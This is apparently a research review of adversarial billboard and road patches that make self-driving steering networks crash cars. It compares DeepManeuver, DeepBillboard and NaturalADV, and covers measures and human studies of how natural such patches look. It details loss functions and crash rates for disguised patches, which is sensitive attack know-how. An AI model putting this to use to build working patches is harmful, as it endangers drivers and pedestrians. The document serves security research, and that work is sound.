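### How fair is the comparison?

Von Stein and colleagues had no runnable code for DeepBillboard, so they rebuilt it from the published description and the incomplete repository. An error in the rebuilt version could make DeepManeuver look better than it is. In response, they say they gave all three methods the same loss, starting colour and number of optimisation steps. They have also published their code and study data for others to check.

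The same settings may not be best for every method. Zhou and colleagues preferred starting colours such as gold, while von Stein and colleagues started every patch from grey. They argue that a colour value already at its maximum hampers the optimisation. This is true of the first steps, since such a value can only go down, but they don't report a run with the original gold.

The choice of recordings is a bigger concern. According to von Stein and colleagues, DeepBillboard used one drive along the normal path and DBB+ used two. Neither included the abnormal driving that Zhou and colleagues had added for their road test, or drives with random steering noise like those of Yang and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows that images from off the path help, but not that the simulator has to produce them during the optimisation. A version of DBB+ with deliberately disturbed drives would be a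 stronger baseline, and if it came close to DeepManeuver, developers could avoid most of the extra computation.

Von Stein and colleagues acknowledge that DeepBillboard performed worse in their tests than the original results suggest. They point out that Zhou and colleagues' car never acted on the predictions and so stayed close to the path for which the patch was made. This probably explains much of the decline, but the network, camera, billboard and grid also differed, so the effect of the closed loop can't be isolated.

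The main limit on what the success rates mean is the network tested. DAVE-2 is simpler than current designs, and von Stein and colleagues trained it with just enough data to drive consistently on one track. They expect all three methods to be weaker against a better network, but they consider this one good enough to show how the methods differ. That argument is reasonable for the ranking on this network, but the rates may not hold for others. Almost any patch can push this network off a straight road to the right, an unusual weakness that a better-balanced network might not share. Von Stein and colleagues planned further tests with other networks, vehicles, roads and surfaces.

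## What makes a patch look natural, and how is that measured?

DeepManeuver's patches are grids of coloured squares that don't look like advertisements. According to Von Stein, people can easily spot and remove such a patch, and the test images are unlike anything the car would normally meet on the road. A natural-looking patch should avoid both problems, but researchers use "natural" for several properties, and a patch can have one without the others.

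### Four meanings of "natural"

In attacks on the whole image, "natural" usually means that the change is too small to see. This standard is of little use for a patch, which covers so little of the image that its colours must change visibly to have much effect.

A visible patch may instead resemble a particular ordinary image, such as an advertisement chosen by the attacker. It can look natural even if it differs obviously from that image when the two are side by side, because a driver sees only the patch.

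A patch can also look like an ordinary picture and still not fit its surroundings, as a photograph of a cat would on asphalt. Von Stein makes this criticism of the patches produced by MVPatch, a method for attacking networks that detect people. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead designed their attack to suit the object it appears on, a traffic sign. They trained an image generator on clean and damaged signs so that a short list of numbers could describe the damage, then searched for numbers that made a classifier misread the sign. The results look like rust, cracks, dirt or peeling paint, which people expect to see on an old sign.

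Finally, natural can mean that a patch resembles the network's training data. This has little to do with what people expect. Any driver would ignore a perfume advertisement, but a training set of country roads may not contain one. A piece of lane marking on a billboard would look bizarre to a driver, even though the training data is full of similar features.

Von Stein's 2024 dissertation proposal divides natural patches into two types. The first type uses only features from the steering network's training data. To make these patches, von Stein planned to train a decoder, a network that turns compact codes into images, on the steering network's training images. The decoder would then sit in front of the steering network during optimisation and pull the patch towards features from those images. The second type may go beyond the training data but must look like a realistic image. To make these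 patches, von Stein planned to have an image generator restyle a finished DeepManeuver patch, using a text prompt with words such as "museum" and "advertisement".

A developer would learn something different from each type of patch. If a patch made of training features steers the car off the road, the network misreads things that were in its training data. If only a realistic but new picture does so, the training data may have lacked variety.

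Von Stein adopts a definition under which an example is unnatural if it is statistically unlikely to occur when the system is in use. By this definition, a patch can look realistic and still be unnatural. An advertisement tuned to one network's weights may look like any other advertisement, but a car has practically no chance of encountering that exact picture by accident. A developer who wants to know how often ordinary pictures cause steering errors would do better to test a large sample of real advertisements.

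### Comparing a patch with a target

SSIM is a common score for how closely a patch resembles a chosen image, and NaturalADV, a method for making steering patches look ordinary, uses it too. It compares two images x and y in small windows and averages the results. For one window,

SSIM(x, y) = [ (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) ] · [ (2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) ]

where μ is the mean brightness, σ² the variance and σₓᵧ the covariance, which is positive if the two images are light and dark in the same places. The first fraction compares luminance, and the second compares contrast and structure together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by almost zero. On the 0-to-255 scale they are usually about 6.5 and 58.5.

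Take a target of four grey pixels, with a dark stripe on the left and a light one on the right:

| Patch | Top row | Bottom row | SSIM with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100, 140 | 100, 140 | 1 |
| Brighter | 140, 180 | 140, 180 | 0.96 |
| Stripes swapped | 140, 100 | 140, 100 | −0.86 |
| Stripes turned sideways | 100, 100 | 140, 140 | 0.07 |

The target has a mean of 120 and a variance of 400. The brighter patch has a mean of 160 and the same pattern, so the second fraction is 1 and the first is

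(2·120·160 + 6.5) / (120² + 160² + 6.5) = 0.96

With the stripes swapped, the means are equal but the covariance is −400. The first fraction is then 1, and the second is

(2·(−400) + 58.5) / (400 + 400 + 58.5) = −0.86

Every pixel in both patches differs from the target by exactly 40 levels, so a plain pixel difference would be the same for both. SSIM is closer to what people see, since they can still recognise a picture when it is made brighter.

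SSIM measures how closely an image matches the target, not whether either image would look normal on a billboard. The sideways stripes are just as ordinary as the target, but they score almost 0 because they are a different picture. If the target were coloured noise, an exact copy of it would score 1.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) replaces the pixel statistics with the inner workings of an image-recognition network. Both images go through the network, and the score adds up the differences between their activations:

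d(x, y) = Σₗ mean ‖ wₗ · ( Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(y) ) ‖²

Here Fₗ is the normalised output of layer l, the mean runs over all positions in the image, and the weights wₗ come from human judgements of which of two altered images looks closer to an original. Identical images score 0. LPIPS can give a low score to similar textures that don't line up pixel by pixel, but it still needs a target. It also relies on a neural network, the kind of system adversarial patterns are made to disturb.

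Total variation needs no target. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the patch p:

TV(p) = Σ ( |p(i+1, j) − p(i, j)| + |p(i, j+1) − p(i, j)| )

Researchers usually add total variation to the loss as a penalty, which removes speckle and makes the patch smoother. Patel and colleagues penalise abrupt differences in their billboard videos for the same reason. But a smooth patch doesn't necessarily look natural. All four patches in the table have a total variation of 80, and a blank grey board has 0. A smear of odd colours can therefore score better on this measure than an advertisement full of small print.

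### Asking people

None of these scores measures whether a person would notice anything odd. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys 48 attacks that alter objects in the world. Twenty of the papers claim that their attack looks natural or inconspicuous, and 11 of those 20 report no experiment to check the claim. The count is higher in *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness*, where the paper-by-paper list gives no evaluation method for 14 of the 20, including PhysGAN, the billboard attack by Kong and colleagues.

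Only five papers used human participants to measure naturalness, and their results are hard to compare because the questions differed. In one study, participants had to identify the object. In others, they said whether the image was "natural and realistic" (yes or no), gave a score from 1 to 10, or gave a ranking.

Li and colleagues therefore had people rate several attacks under the same conditions. They used CARLA to produce 2,688 images of cars with no pattern, an ordinary painted picture or one of five published adversarial camouflages. These attacks target networks that recognise vehicles, so the patterns are on the cars rather than on billboards. Each version appears in two places, by day and by night, at three distances and from 32 angles.

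The 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The screen then went dark, and they pressed a key from 1 for bad to 5 for excellent. Each person rated 320 images. The average ratings were as follows:

| Car | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No pattern | 3.93 |
| Ordinary painted picture | 2.85 |
| MeshAdv | 2.77 |
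| UPC | 2.48 |
| AdvCam | 2.44 |
| DAS | 2.30 |
| CAMOU | 2.13 |

Li and colleagues stress that even the best attack scored far below the clean car. A car painted with an ordinary picture is a fairer comparison, for the same reason that a steering test needs a benign patch. Painting any picture on the car lowered its naturalness score by 1.08 points, and MeshAdv lowered it by only 0.08 more. The other four attacks scored 0.37 to 0.72 points below the ordinary picture, and these gaps are a better estimate of how unnatural the adversarial patterns themselves looked. On a billboard, where people expect a picture, adding one would probably lower the score much less.

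The question was a weak point, because Li and colleagues told participants to judge whether the picture was "natural and beautiful", and an ugly advertisement can still be an ordinary sight. The participants also didn't agree closely, with agreement between raters at 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.34 after the team discarded the ratings that fitted worst with the rest, but doing that was bound to raise it. Averages over at least ten people per image are steadier than individual ratings, but they may hide differences in what people consider natural.

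### What changed the ratings

Viewing conditions mattered more than the choice of picture. Li and colleagues found that the same attacks looked more natural from further away, in daylight and from certain angles, and that such changes alone improved naturalness by up to 35%. Neither the background nor the network the pattern was made to fool had a significant effect. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at ten metres and from some angles. A team that shows raters only one flattering view of its patch can therefore misjudge how natural it looks.

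Three of the attacks imitate a chosen image. When the team replaced the original bird, Pikachu or smiley face with a cat, which had the highest ratings, the scores rose by 5% to 8%. A separate study of 28 people by Li and colleagues helps to explain this. Half of them chose which of two pictures looked more natural by itself, and they favoured a flower, a bird and a cat. The other half chose which would look more natural on a car, and they favoured a cat, a dog and Pikachu. So for people too, resembling an ordinary image is different from fitting the place, and a score computed on the patch alone can measure only the resemblance.

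Cars also received lower ratings when people's gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest designing patterns that draw the eye elsewhere. This may not work, since an odd appearance could be what makes people stare. DAS was designed to escape human attention, yet it produced no distinctive gaze pattern and had the second-lowest rating.

### Do automatic scores agree with people?

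Collecting ratings is slow, so Li and colleagues checked whether a program could predict them. They computed rank correlations, which are 1 if the program orders the images as people do and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also built their own model, the Dual Prior Alignment network (DPA). For comparison, the table includes ResNet50, a standard image network, and HyperIQA, a network designed to judge image quality. All the methods except SSIM, which needs no training, were trained on the new ratings.

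| Method | Same attacks | Unseen attacks | Photographs of a toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| ResNet50 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| HyperIQA | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

LPIPS was almost useless, and on the photographs its correlation had the wrong sign, assuming the reported signs account for LPIPS measuring distance rather than similarity. Li and colleagues suspect that the adversarial patterns disturb the network inside LPIPS. They advise against using either SSIM or LPIPS to measure the naturalness of physical attacks, though they consider SSIM the best substitute if DPA isn't available. But SSIM's correlation of 0.46 may not carry over to billboards. The reference image was presumably the same view of the unpainted car, so SSIM mostly measured how much the paint had changed the scene. For a billboard patch,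 the reference would normally be the advertisement it imitates.

DPA begins with a ResNet50, which turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x). The model also learns one prototype zₖ, a list of the same length, for each rating k from 1 to 5. The probability of a rating depends on how closely f(x) points in the direction of its prototype:

pₖ = exp( cos( f(x), zₖ ) ) / Σⱼ exp( cos( f(x), zⱼ ) )

The predicted score is the average rating under these probabilities, Σ k·pₖ. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the score can only range from about 1.9 to about 4.1. The average rating for each kind of car falls within this range, but some individual images have average ratings outside it, and DPA can't match those ratings exactly.

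Training minimises three errors at once. The first is the squared difference between the predicted and actual average ratings. The second compares the probabilities pₖ with the distribution of people's ratings, because participants said they often hesitated between two values. The third compares a map of the image areas that most influenced the prediction with a map of where people looked. Li and colleagues added this third error because other networks had based their ratings on irrelevant background details.

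These additions raised the correlation only moderately, from 0.69 for the plain ResNet50 to 0.75, so most of the advantage over SSIM came from training on human ratings. That advantage shrinks from 0.29 to 0.09 on attacks that were absent from training, and to 0.07 on photographs, which matters because a developer would want to use the model on new patches.

Li and colleagues also used DPA to guide an attack, by adding its score to the loss for DAS. Eleven new participants rated the resulting camouflage about 19% higher than the original, and it fooled the target network slightly more often. The ratings had to come from people because an optimiser that can fool one network could also fool DPA.

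### Newer rating studies

A later study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), sets a stricter standard. It tested six attacks that recolour or redraw whole photographs to fool an image classifier. The 346 people who gave complete answers each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real).

A study that finds no significant difference between real and altered images may have had too few raters to detect one. Fazlija and colleagues therefore required evidence that the average ratings were within 0.2 points of each other. None of the six attacks met this requirement. Failing this test doesn't by itself prove that people can see the difference, but the gaps were between 1.1 and 2.7 points, which leaves little doubt that they can. Participants knew that some images had been altered and first had to pass a test in spotting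 alterations, so a driver who glances at a billboard for two seconds would be much easier to deceive.

Fazlija and colleagues also compared the ratings with 15 automatic scores that use a reference image, including SSIM and LPIPS. None reliably matched human judgement across all six attacks. Scores that compare whole collections of images did even worse. NCF, an attack whose garish recolouring people found the easiest to spot, scored best on them overall. Von Stein had proposed scores of this kind for comparing patched images with the training data. They may still suit that purpose, because closeness to the training data is a different property from looking normal to people.

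Von Stein also proposed using a language model to rate naturalness on a large scale. Fazlija and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can process images. It classified 96% of the real photographs as real and detected about nine in ten altered images from four of the six attacks. For the other two, it detected 61% and 29%, with the lower rate for the attack that people also found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better, but a model that detects only the obvious cases is useful mainly for filtering out bad patches before people see the rest.

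Both human studies asked about whole images. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on networks that control robots, focuses more on the patch and its surroundings. The researchers inserted eight patches from each method into the same ten scenes, cut out the area around each patch and computed automatic scores on these 80 crops. Developers could do the same with a billboard at several distances from the car. However, the robot study used the scene without a patch as its reference, so a score based on it would penalise any picture on the billboard. An ordinary advertisement on the same billboard would be a better reference.

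## How much strength does a steering patch lose when it is made to look natural?

Von Stein measured how much strength a patch loses in a driving simulator in *NATURALADV*, a poster for an AI safety workshop at the 2025 AAAI conference. The original patch made the car crash in 53% of drives. A program then altered the patch in steps to make it look more like an ordinary picture, and the crash rate fell to 22%, 18%, 2% and finally zero. More than half of the loss came at the first step, although the patch did not yet resemble the picture any more closely.

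### From a strong patch towards an ordinary picture

The method, NaturalADV, starts with a strong patch of the kind DeepManeuver produces and a benign target, which is an ordinary picture for the same billboard that the patch should come to resemble. It also needs the steering network and camera images from a drive without an adversarial patch. It changes the strong patch step by step to look more like the target, while trying to keep the network's predictions close to those the original patch causes.

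Von Stein gives the loss as

loss = w₁ · similarity( patch_natural, patch_orig ) + w₂ · L1( DNN(imgs + patch_orig), DNN(imgs + patch_natural) )

where patch_orig is the strong patch, DNN the steering network and imgs the camera images. L1 is the absolute difference between two sets of predictions. The weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1 in all the tests, set the priority of appearance and steering.

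As printed, this formula can't do what the poster describes. The symbol patch_natural stands for the benign target in one definition and for the current version of the patch in another. If it means the target, the first term compares two fixed pictures, so the program can't change it. If it means the current patch, the first term compares that patch with the strong one, and the benign target doesn't appear in the formula.

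The signs also conflict if the similarity score is SSIM, which von Stein used in the tests. SSIM rises as two pictures become more alike, so the search should increase the first term and decrease the second, but neither minimising nor maximising the sum does both. SSIM has to be turned into a distance, such as 1 − SSIM, before the sum can be minimised. The poster's other options, the Geman-McClure and Welsch functions, already work with minimisation because they measure difference and are zero for identical pictures.

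With a for the strong patch, b for the benign target and p for the current patch, the intended loss is presumably

loss(p) = w₁ · ( 1 − SSIM(p, b) ) + w₂ · mean | f(xᵢ + p) − f(xᵢ + a) |

The results table supports this reading because it gives the SSIM between each finished patch and the benign target. The mistakes are therefore probably in the poster's notation and not in the program.

Even in this form, the second term penalises any departure from the strong patch's effect, including a larger shift. If the strong patch shifts a prediction by 0.2 to the right, a new patch that shifts it by 0.3 gets the same penalty as one that shifts it by 0.1. So if an ordinary-looking picture worked better than the strong patch, the search would not favour it for that.

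### How the two aims compete

At each step the program applies the fast gradient sign method to the loss, so every colour value moves by the same amount and the gradient decides only whether it goes up or down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising one red value by a level would reduce the distance from the target by 0.0010 and increase the prediction error by 0.0004. With weights of 0.25 for similarity and 0.75 for prediction, the loss would change by

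0.25 · (−0.0010) + 0.75 · 0.0004 = +0.00005

so the program lowers the red value to protect the steering effect. With equal weights the change would be −0.0003, and the program raises the value to make the patch look more like the target. Both steps have the same size. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction of many colour values at once.

The optimization starts from the strong patch, so the prediction error is initially zero and its gradient is normally zero too. The similarity term alone then determines the first step, which is the same whether that term's weight is 0.10 or 0.90 because the update uses only the sign of the gradient. The prediction term can counteract the similarity term only after the patch has changed.

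Equal weights also don't make the two aims equally important, because the terms have different scales. The strong patch has an SSIM of 0.24 with the target, which is a distance of 0.76. Steering differences tend to be smaller, and the average angle errors in the *DeepManeuver* study were often below 0.3. If the network's predictions under the strong patch and under the benign picture differ by 0.2 on average, equal weights give the strong patch a loss of 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38 and the benign picture a loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. In this example, the benign picture scores better once the similarity weight exceeds about 0.21.

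The formula that converts SSIM to a distance also shifts this balance. Docs.rs' *RGBA Structural Similarity* documents an image-comparison tool that uses 1/SSIM − 1. With that formula, the strong patch has a distance of about 3.2, and the benign picture would score better at similarity weights above about 0.06. The weights in the results below are best treated as settings of the program that produced them.

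### The results

The table gives the results for seven pairs of weights. Von Stein measured the average deviation from the centre of the road, which includes any deviation that would occur without an adversarial patch. The last column therefore subtracts the 2.23 metres measured with the benign picture (bottom row).

| Weight on similarity | Weight on prediction | SSIM with target | Crash rate | Average deviation | Above benign picture |
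|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 53% | 2.75 m | 0.52 m |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 22% | 2.45 m | 0.22 m |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 18% | 2.37 m | 0.14 m |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 2% | 2.31 m | 0.08 m |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0% | 2.21 m | −0.02 m |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0% | 2.24 m | 0.01 m |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 2.23 m | 0 m |

Von Stein concludes that strength diminishes as SSIM rises. This is true of the table as a whole, but the relationship is uneven. Between the first two rows, the crash rate drops by 31 percentage points and the extra deviation by 0.30 metres, in each case about 58% of the original effect, yet SSIM also falls slightly, from 0.24 to 0.21. In the next step, SSIM rises by 0.12 while the crash rate drops by only four points. After that, a similar rise in SSIM comes with a 16-point drop.

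The two measures of strength mostly agree. If each drive that ends in a crash had an average deviation one metre larger than normal, and the patch had no effect on the other drives, the extra deviation in the first four rows would be 0.53, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.02 metres. These are close to the actual figures except at equal weights, where the patch may still push the car slightly in drives that don't end in a crash. But the difference is only 6 centimetres, and the next row deviates 2 centimetres less than the benign picture, so it could also be chance.

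Subtracting the benign row is only approximate, because the deviation measures distance from the centre but not direction. If the car normally drives 2.23 metres to the right of the centre, a patch that pushes it one metre to the left lowers the average deviation.

### Why the first step might cost so much

One explanation is that the camera images come from a drive without an adversarial patch, so they show the billboard only from the normal path. Part of a DeepManeuver patch's strength comes from its effect after the car has left that path, and NaturalADV's loss function does nothing to preserve that effect. A modified patch could lead the network to nearly the same steering predictions as the original patch on the recorded images and still let the car recover once it starts to drift. Von Stein notes that NaturalADV could run inside DeepManeuver's loop, which would supply the missing views,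 but the poster gives no results for that combination.

Crashes also depend on whether the car drifts far enough to leave the road. For the BeamNG car in the *DeepManeuver* study, the earlier drift formula gives about 0.9 metres less drift if the push is 0.05 weaker for two and a half seconds. That can be enough to keep a car on the road, so even a small prediction error may prevent many crashes.

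The fixed step size may have contributed too. If the similarity term moves all the colours by a full step and the prediction term then moves some of them back, the patch can change without looking more like the target. Testing smaller steps, or an optimiser that takes gradient size into account, would show how much the step size matters.

There is some evidence that the search stopped well short of its best solution. With a similarity weight of 0.90, the finished patch has an SSIM of 0.70, so the similarity term alone adds 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 to the loss. The unmodified benign picture would have no similarity loss. If steering runs from −1 to 1, the network's predictions with that picture can differ from those with the strong patch by at most 2, so the picture's total loss would be at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, which is lower than the finished patch's. This calculation assumes that the program uses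 1 − SSIM as the similarity loss and averages the prediction errors.

The table therefore doesn't give the greatest strength possible at each level of similarity. A better search might find patches that are both closer to the target and more effective.

### Does the patch still work at equal weights?

When similarity and prediction have equal weights, the crash rate is 2%, so the patch has lost about 96% of its original effect. Von Stein says the patch retains the ability to crash the car at this setting, which is true only in the sense that at least one drive ended in a crash.

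The poster doesn't give the number of drives behind each percentage. A rate of 2% requires at least about 40 drives, because one crash in fewer drives would round to 3% or more. If each row covered 50 drives, 2% would be a single crash. The benign picture caused no crashes, but a car with a true crash rate of almost 6% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 50 drives without one, so the two pictures would be practically indistinguishable. If each row covered 500 drives, ten crashes against none would be fairly good evidence that the patch still had some effect.

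The drop from 53% to 22% is better supported than the drop from 22% to 18%. With only 50 independent drives per row, the first drop would be more than three standard errors and the second about half of one, so the patches in the second and third rows may be equally strong.

If each row rests on a single patch, repeated drives don't show how much the results might vary if the search were run again with the same weights. Unlike the *DeepManeuver* study, the poster describes only one original patch and one target, so its percentages may apply only to that pair.

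The row with a similarity weight of 0.25 is better evidence that a disguised patch can keep some strength, since the car still crashed in 18% of drives. However, that patch has an SSIM of only 0.33 with the target, compared with 0.24 for the undisguised patch.

### Where does "natural" begin?

How much strength a patch loses depends on how much resemblance counts as natural. If an SSIM of 0.33 were enough, the patch would keep about a third of its crash rate. At 0.46 it would keep about 4%, and at 0.51 it would keep none. Von Stein didn't ask anyone to rate the patches, so the table doesn't show which SSIM is high enough for a patch to look natural.

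Judging by the pictures, the required score would probably be high. Von Stein observes that the original patch's colours remain visible even at a similarity weight of 0.90, where SSIM is 0.70. SSIM penalises a shift in average brightness only lightly, as the earlier four-pixel example showed. So if the program applies SSIM to red, green and blue separately, a large area can have the wrong tint and still score well as long as its pattern of light and dark is right.

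The patch in this test stopped having a measurable effect on crashes while its colours were still unnatural. No row combines a convincing appearance with a high crash rate. People might tolerate strange colours in an advertisement better than SSIM values suggest, but only human ratings could show whether they do.

Human judgements of naturalness can be compared with attack strength, as *CNCA* (2024) does for camouflage that hides vehicles from detection networks. The researchers generated several textures from the same text prompt, varying a limit on the adversarial part, and asked people to rank them by naturalness and by how well they fitted the prompt. A looser limit made the attack stronger and the textures less natural. The rankings only compare the textures with each other, so they can't show whether even the most natural one would pass as ordinary.

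*MVPatch* (2023) comes closer to a threshold. Raising the weight on naturalness from 1 to 3 increased an automatic naturalness score from 35.59 to 81.01 and weakened the attack. Feedback from 20 participants suggested that patches scoring above 75, which the program reached at a weight of 2.5, generally looked more natural, and that higher weights brought little further improvement. With a similar test on steering patches, a developer could find the point beyond which weakening the attack further barely improves the patch's appearance. The value of 75 can't be applied to NaturalADV because it comes from a different score and a different kind of picture.

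The poster also reports results for only one setting, which it describes as similar to a DeepBillboard attack, and doesn't compare steering networks. Its original patch, with a crash rate of 53%, was much weaker than the strongest ones in the *DeepManeuver* study, where some combinations of road and direction produced failures in almost every drive. A patch that strong might still work after more changes to its appearance. But a network with more balanced training might resist even the original patch, which would then have little strength to lose.

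### The later dissertation

Von Stein's July 2025 dissertation includes a broader study of NaturalADV. According to its abstract, the definition of naturalness and the optimisation method can both greatly affect a patch's strength. Patches can keep the natural look of a benign picture and still cause system-level failures.

This result is more hopeful than the poster's table, but the two may well be compatible. The *NaturalADV* abstract describes a framework that accepts several naturalness measures and gradient methods, while the table covers only SSIM with the fast gradient sign method. If that search stopped early, another optimiser could recover some of the lost strength.

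A different definition of naturalness would change which alterations are cheap. The Geman-McClure function, for example, can give a colour difference of d levels the cost

d² / ( d² + c² )

where c is a constant. With c = 20, a difference of 40 levels costs 0.80 and a difference of 120 levels costs 0.97. Making a wrong colour three times as wrong thus adds little. The program could leave most of the advertisement intact and put strong colours into a few small areas, whereas squared error would make the larger difference nine times as expensive. People might accept a few bright spots as part of the design, or they might notice them at once, so this definition needs human ratings just as much as SSIM does.

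The abstract gives no crash rates and doesn't name the definitions or optimisers that worked, so its claim that strong patches remain possible is hard to assess. In the poster, von Stein counted a patch with a 2% crash rate as still able to crash the car. If the dissertation achieved a 40% crash rate at a level of naturalness that people accept, that would be a major advance on the results in the table, but 5% would be almost the same finding.

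### Restyling a patch with a diffusion model

The restyling of finished patches that von Stein proposed in 2024 relies on Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. In its image-to-image form, the program first mixes noise into an existing picture x₀:

x = √s · x₀ + √(1 − s) · ε

Here ε is random noise and s is the share of the signal that remains, from 1 for the untouched picture to almost 0 for pure noise. Stable Diffusion adds the noise to a compressed version of the picture. The generator then removes the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. Noise hides fine detail first, because random values average out over larger areas. With moderate noise, the generator can keep the patch's layout and main colours while replacing the coloured squares with realistic detail. With more noise, the prompt determines most of the result.

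In the proposal's one example, von Stein took a strong patch of 20×20 squares and asked for a detailed, colourful advertisement in the style of modern art. Von Stein reports that the result was much more realistic and still had a high structural similarity to the original patch. Because this similarity is measured against the strong patch, and not against a benign picture like the SSIM values in the NaturalADV table, a high value is a reason to hope that the steering effect has survived.

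This reason is weak because the generator has no information about the steering network. It may keep a shape that people recognise but change a colour that affects the network's output. Von Stein planned to vary the prompt and noise level automatically and keep the settings that preserved the effect on a sample of test conditions. The finished patches would then be compared with the original DeepManeuver patches in the simulator.

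The proposal does not report a test of driving past the restyled patch. Neither the 2025 poster nor the dissertation's abstract mentions diffusion, and the poster's method instead moves the patch towards a chosen picture. The example is therefore evidence that a strong patch can be made to look more like art, but there is no evidence yet of how much the restyled patch would still steer a car.

*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), a method for attacking object detectors, connects diffusion more closely to the attack by making it part of the search for a patch. During the search, the program adds noise to the patch, removes it using the same text prompt throughout, and tests the result on the training images. The search can therefore account for how the generator changes the patch. In the paper's tests, the added randomness gave the search more directions for improving the attack, and text guidance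 was crucial for keeping the patch natural.

Von Stein also points to AdvDiffuser, which combines diffusion with projected gradient descent to attack image classifiers without altering the main object. It assumes the attacker controls the rest of the image, which a billboard doesn't allow. *NatADiff* uses diffusion to generate natural-looking images that classifiers get wrong. These methods make diffusion-based attacks on steering more plausible, but an attack on a classifier needs only one mistake on one image, while a steering patch must keep pushing the car in a useful direction as the car approaches.

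Developers could run a fairly simple first test for steering by restyling several strong patches at different noise levels and driving past each one repeatedly in BeamNG. As a control, they could generate pictures from the same prompt, starting from pure noise. If the restyled patches caused more crashes than the control pictures, some of the original attack would have survived the restyling.

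## Why does a natural look cost strength, and must it?

Several researchers treat the loss of strength as unavoidable. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of patches on traffic signs, calls the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth inherent. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) notes the same conflict for patches that people wear to hide from detectors, where strong attacks often use high contrast. There is an argument for this view, but it supports it only partly.

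### The best natural patch

Let A be the set of all patches that fit on a billboard, N the set of those that look natural by some chosen standard, and S(p) the strength of a patch p. Then

max { S(p) : p in N } ≤ max { S(p) : p in A }

because every natural patch also belongs to A. The best natural patch can therefore never beat the best unrestricted one, whatever the measures of strength and naturalness. But the inequality gives no size for the loss. If even one of the strongest patches happens to look natural, the loss is zero.

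The linear approximation gives an idea of what the size depends on. Take a single pixel, and let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the rates at which the steering changes with its red, green and blue values. If each value can move by up to ε, the pixel can shift the steering by

ε · ( |g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| )

If the patch has to be grey, the three values rise and fall together, and the largest possible shift is

ε · |g₁ + g₂ + g₃|

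A grey patch achieves only a third of the full shift when the rates are 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01, but all of it when they are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Restricting a patch to grey can therefore weaken it substantially against a network that responds to colour, but not at all against one that responds to brightness.

The argument also compares the best possible patches, which a real search rarely finds. The search maximises a patch's effect on the available images, but researchers then measure it in other drives. A restriction that prevents overfitting can therefore raise the measured strength, as it did when DeepManeuver's coarse grids beat its fine ones. Ordinary pictures have large areas of similar colour, so a natural look might sometimes help in the same way.

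### A frontier and a curve

For a naturalness score N(p), the true trade-off is the function

F(q) = max { S(p) : N(p) ≥ q }

which gives the greatest strength possible at naturalness q or higher. This function is the frontier. It can only fall or stay level as q rises, because a stricter standard removes patches and never adds any.

Researchers can't compute F directly, so they run one method at several settings and draw a curve through the results. Each patch they find sets a lower bound on F at that point, but a weak patch doesn't rule out a stronger one. NaturalADV's results form such a curve, and they can't all lie on the frontier, because its first step lowered both the crash rate and the similarity to the target. A steep curve may therefore be due more to a poor search than to a steep drop in F as patches become more natural.

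### Stains on the road

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, made patches that look like dirt on asphalt. Their target was OpenPilot, which uses one network to find the lane lines and conventional software to steer along the middle of the lane. It is not an end-to-end steering network, so gradients can't pass all the way from the steering command back to the image. The program bends the planned path instead. In effect it minimises

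L = ± Σ ρ′ₜ(d) + λ · ‖Δ‖

where ρ′ₜ(d) is the slope of the planned path at distance d in frame t, the sign sets the direction of the attack, and Δ is the brightness added to the patch. A larger λ makes the stains fainter.

The search accounts for the car's movement without running a full simulator. A simple model of the car calculates where each steering command would take it. The program then shifts and rotates the recorded road surface to produce the views from the new path, so it needs only one recorded drive.

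Sato and colleagues restricted the appearance of the patch in four ways:

- The program can only brighten an asphalt-coloured base, by the same amount in red, green and blue.
- The stains must stay darker than the lane lines.
- Any lane lines under the patch reappear on top of it unchanged.
- Only part of the patch can change, half of its pixels in the main test.

The team tested 40 ten-second recordings, half from highways and half from local roads, and attacked each one once to the left and once to the right. An attack succeeded if the calculated path reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. The last column below gives the average change in pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale.

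| λ | Successful attacks | Average time to success | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.5% | 0.903 s | 5 levels |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.887 s | 8 levels |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.886 s | 18 levels |

The faintest stains changed the road about a quarter as much as the strongest ones and failed in only two more of the 80 cases. This is the best evidence from a driving system that an attack can look more ordinary and lose little strength. It also fits the calculation for grey patches. A network that finds pale lines on dark asphalt has to respond to brightness, so removing colour may weaken the attack only slightly.

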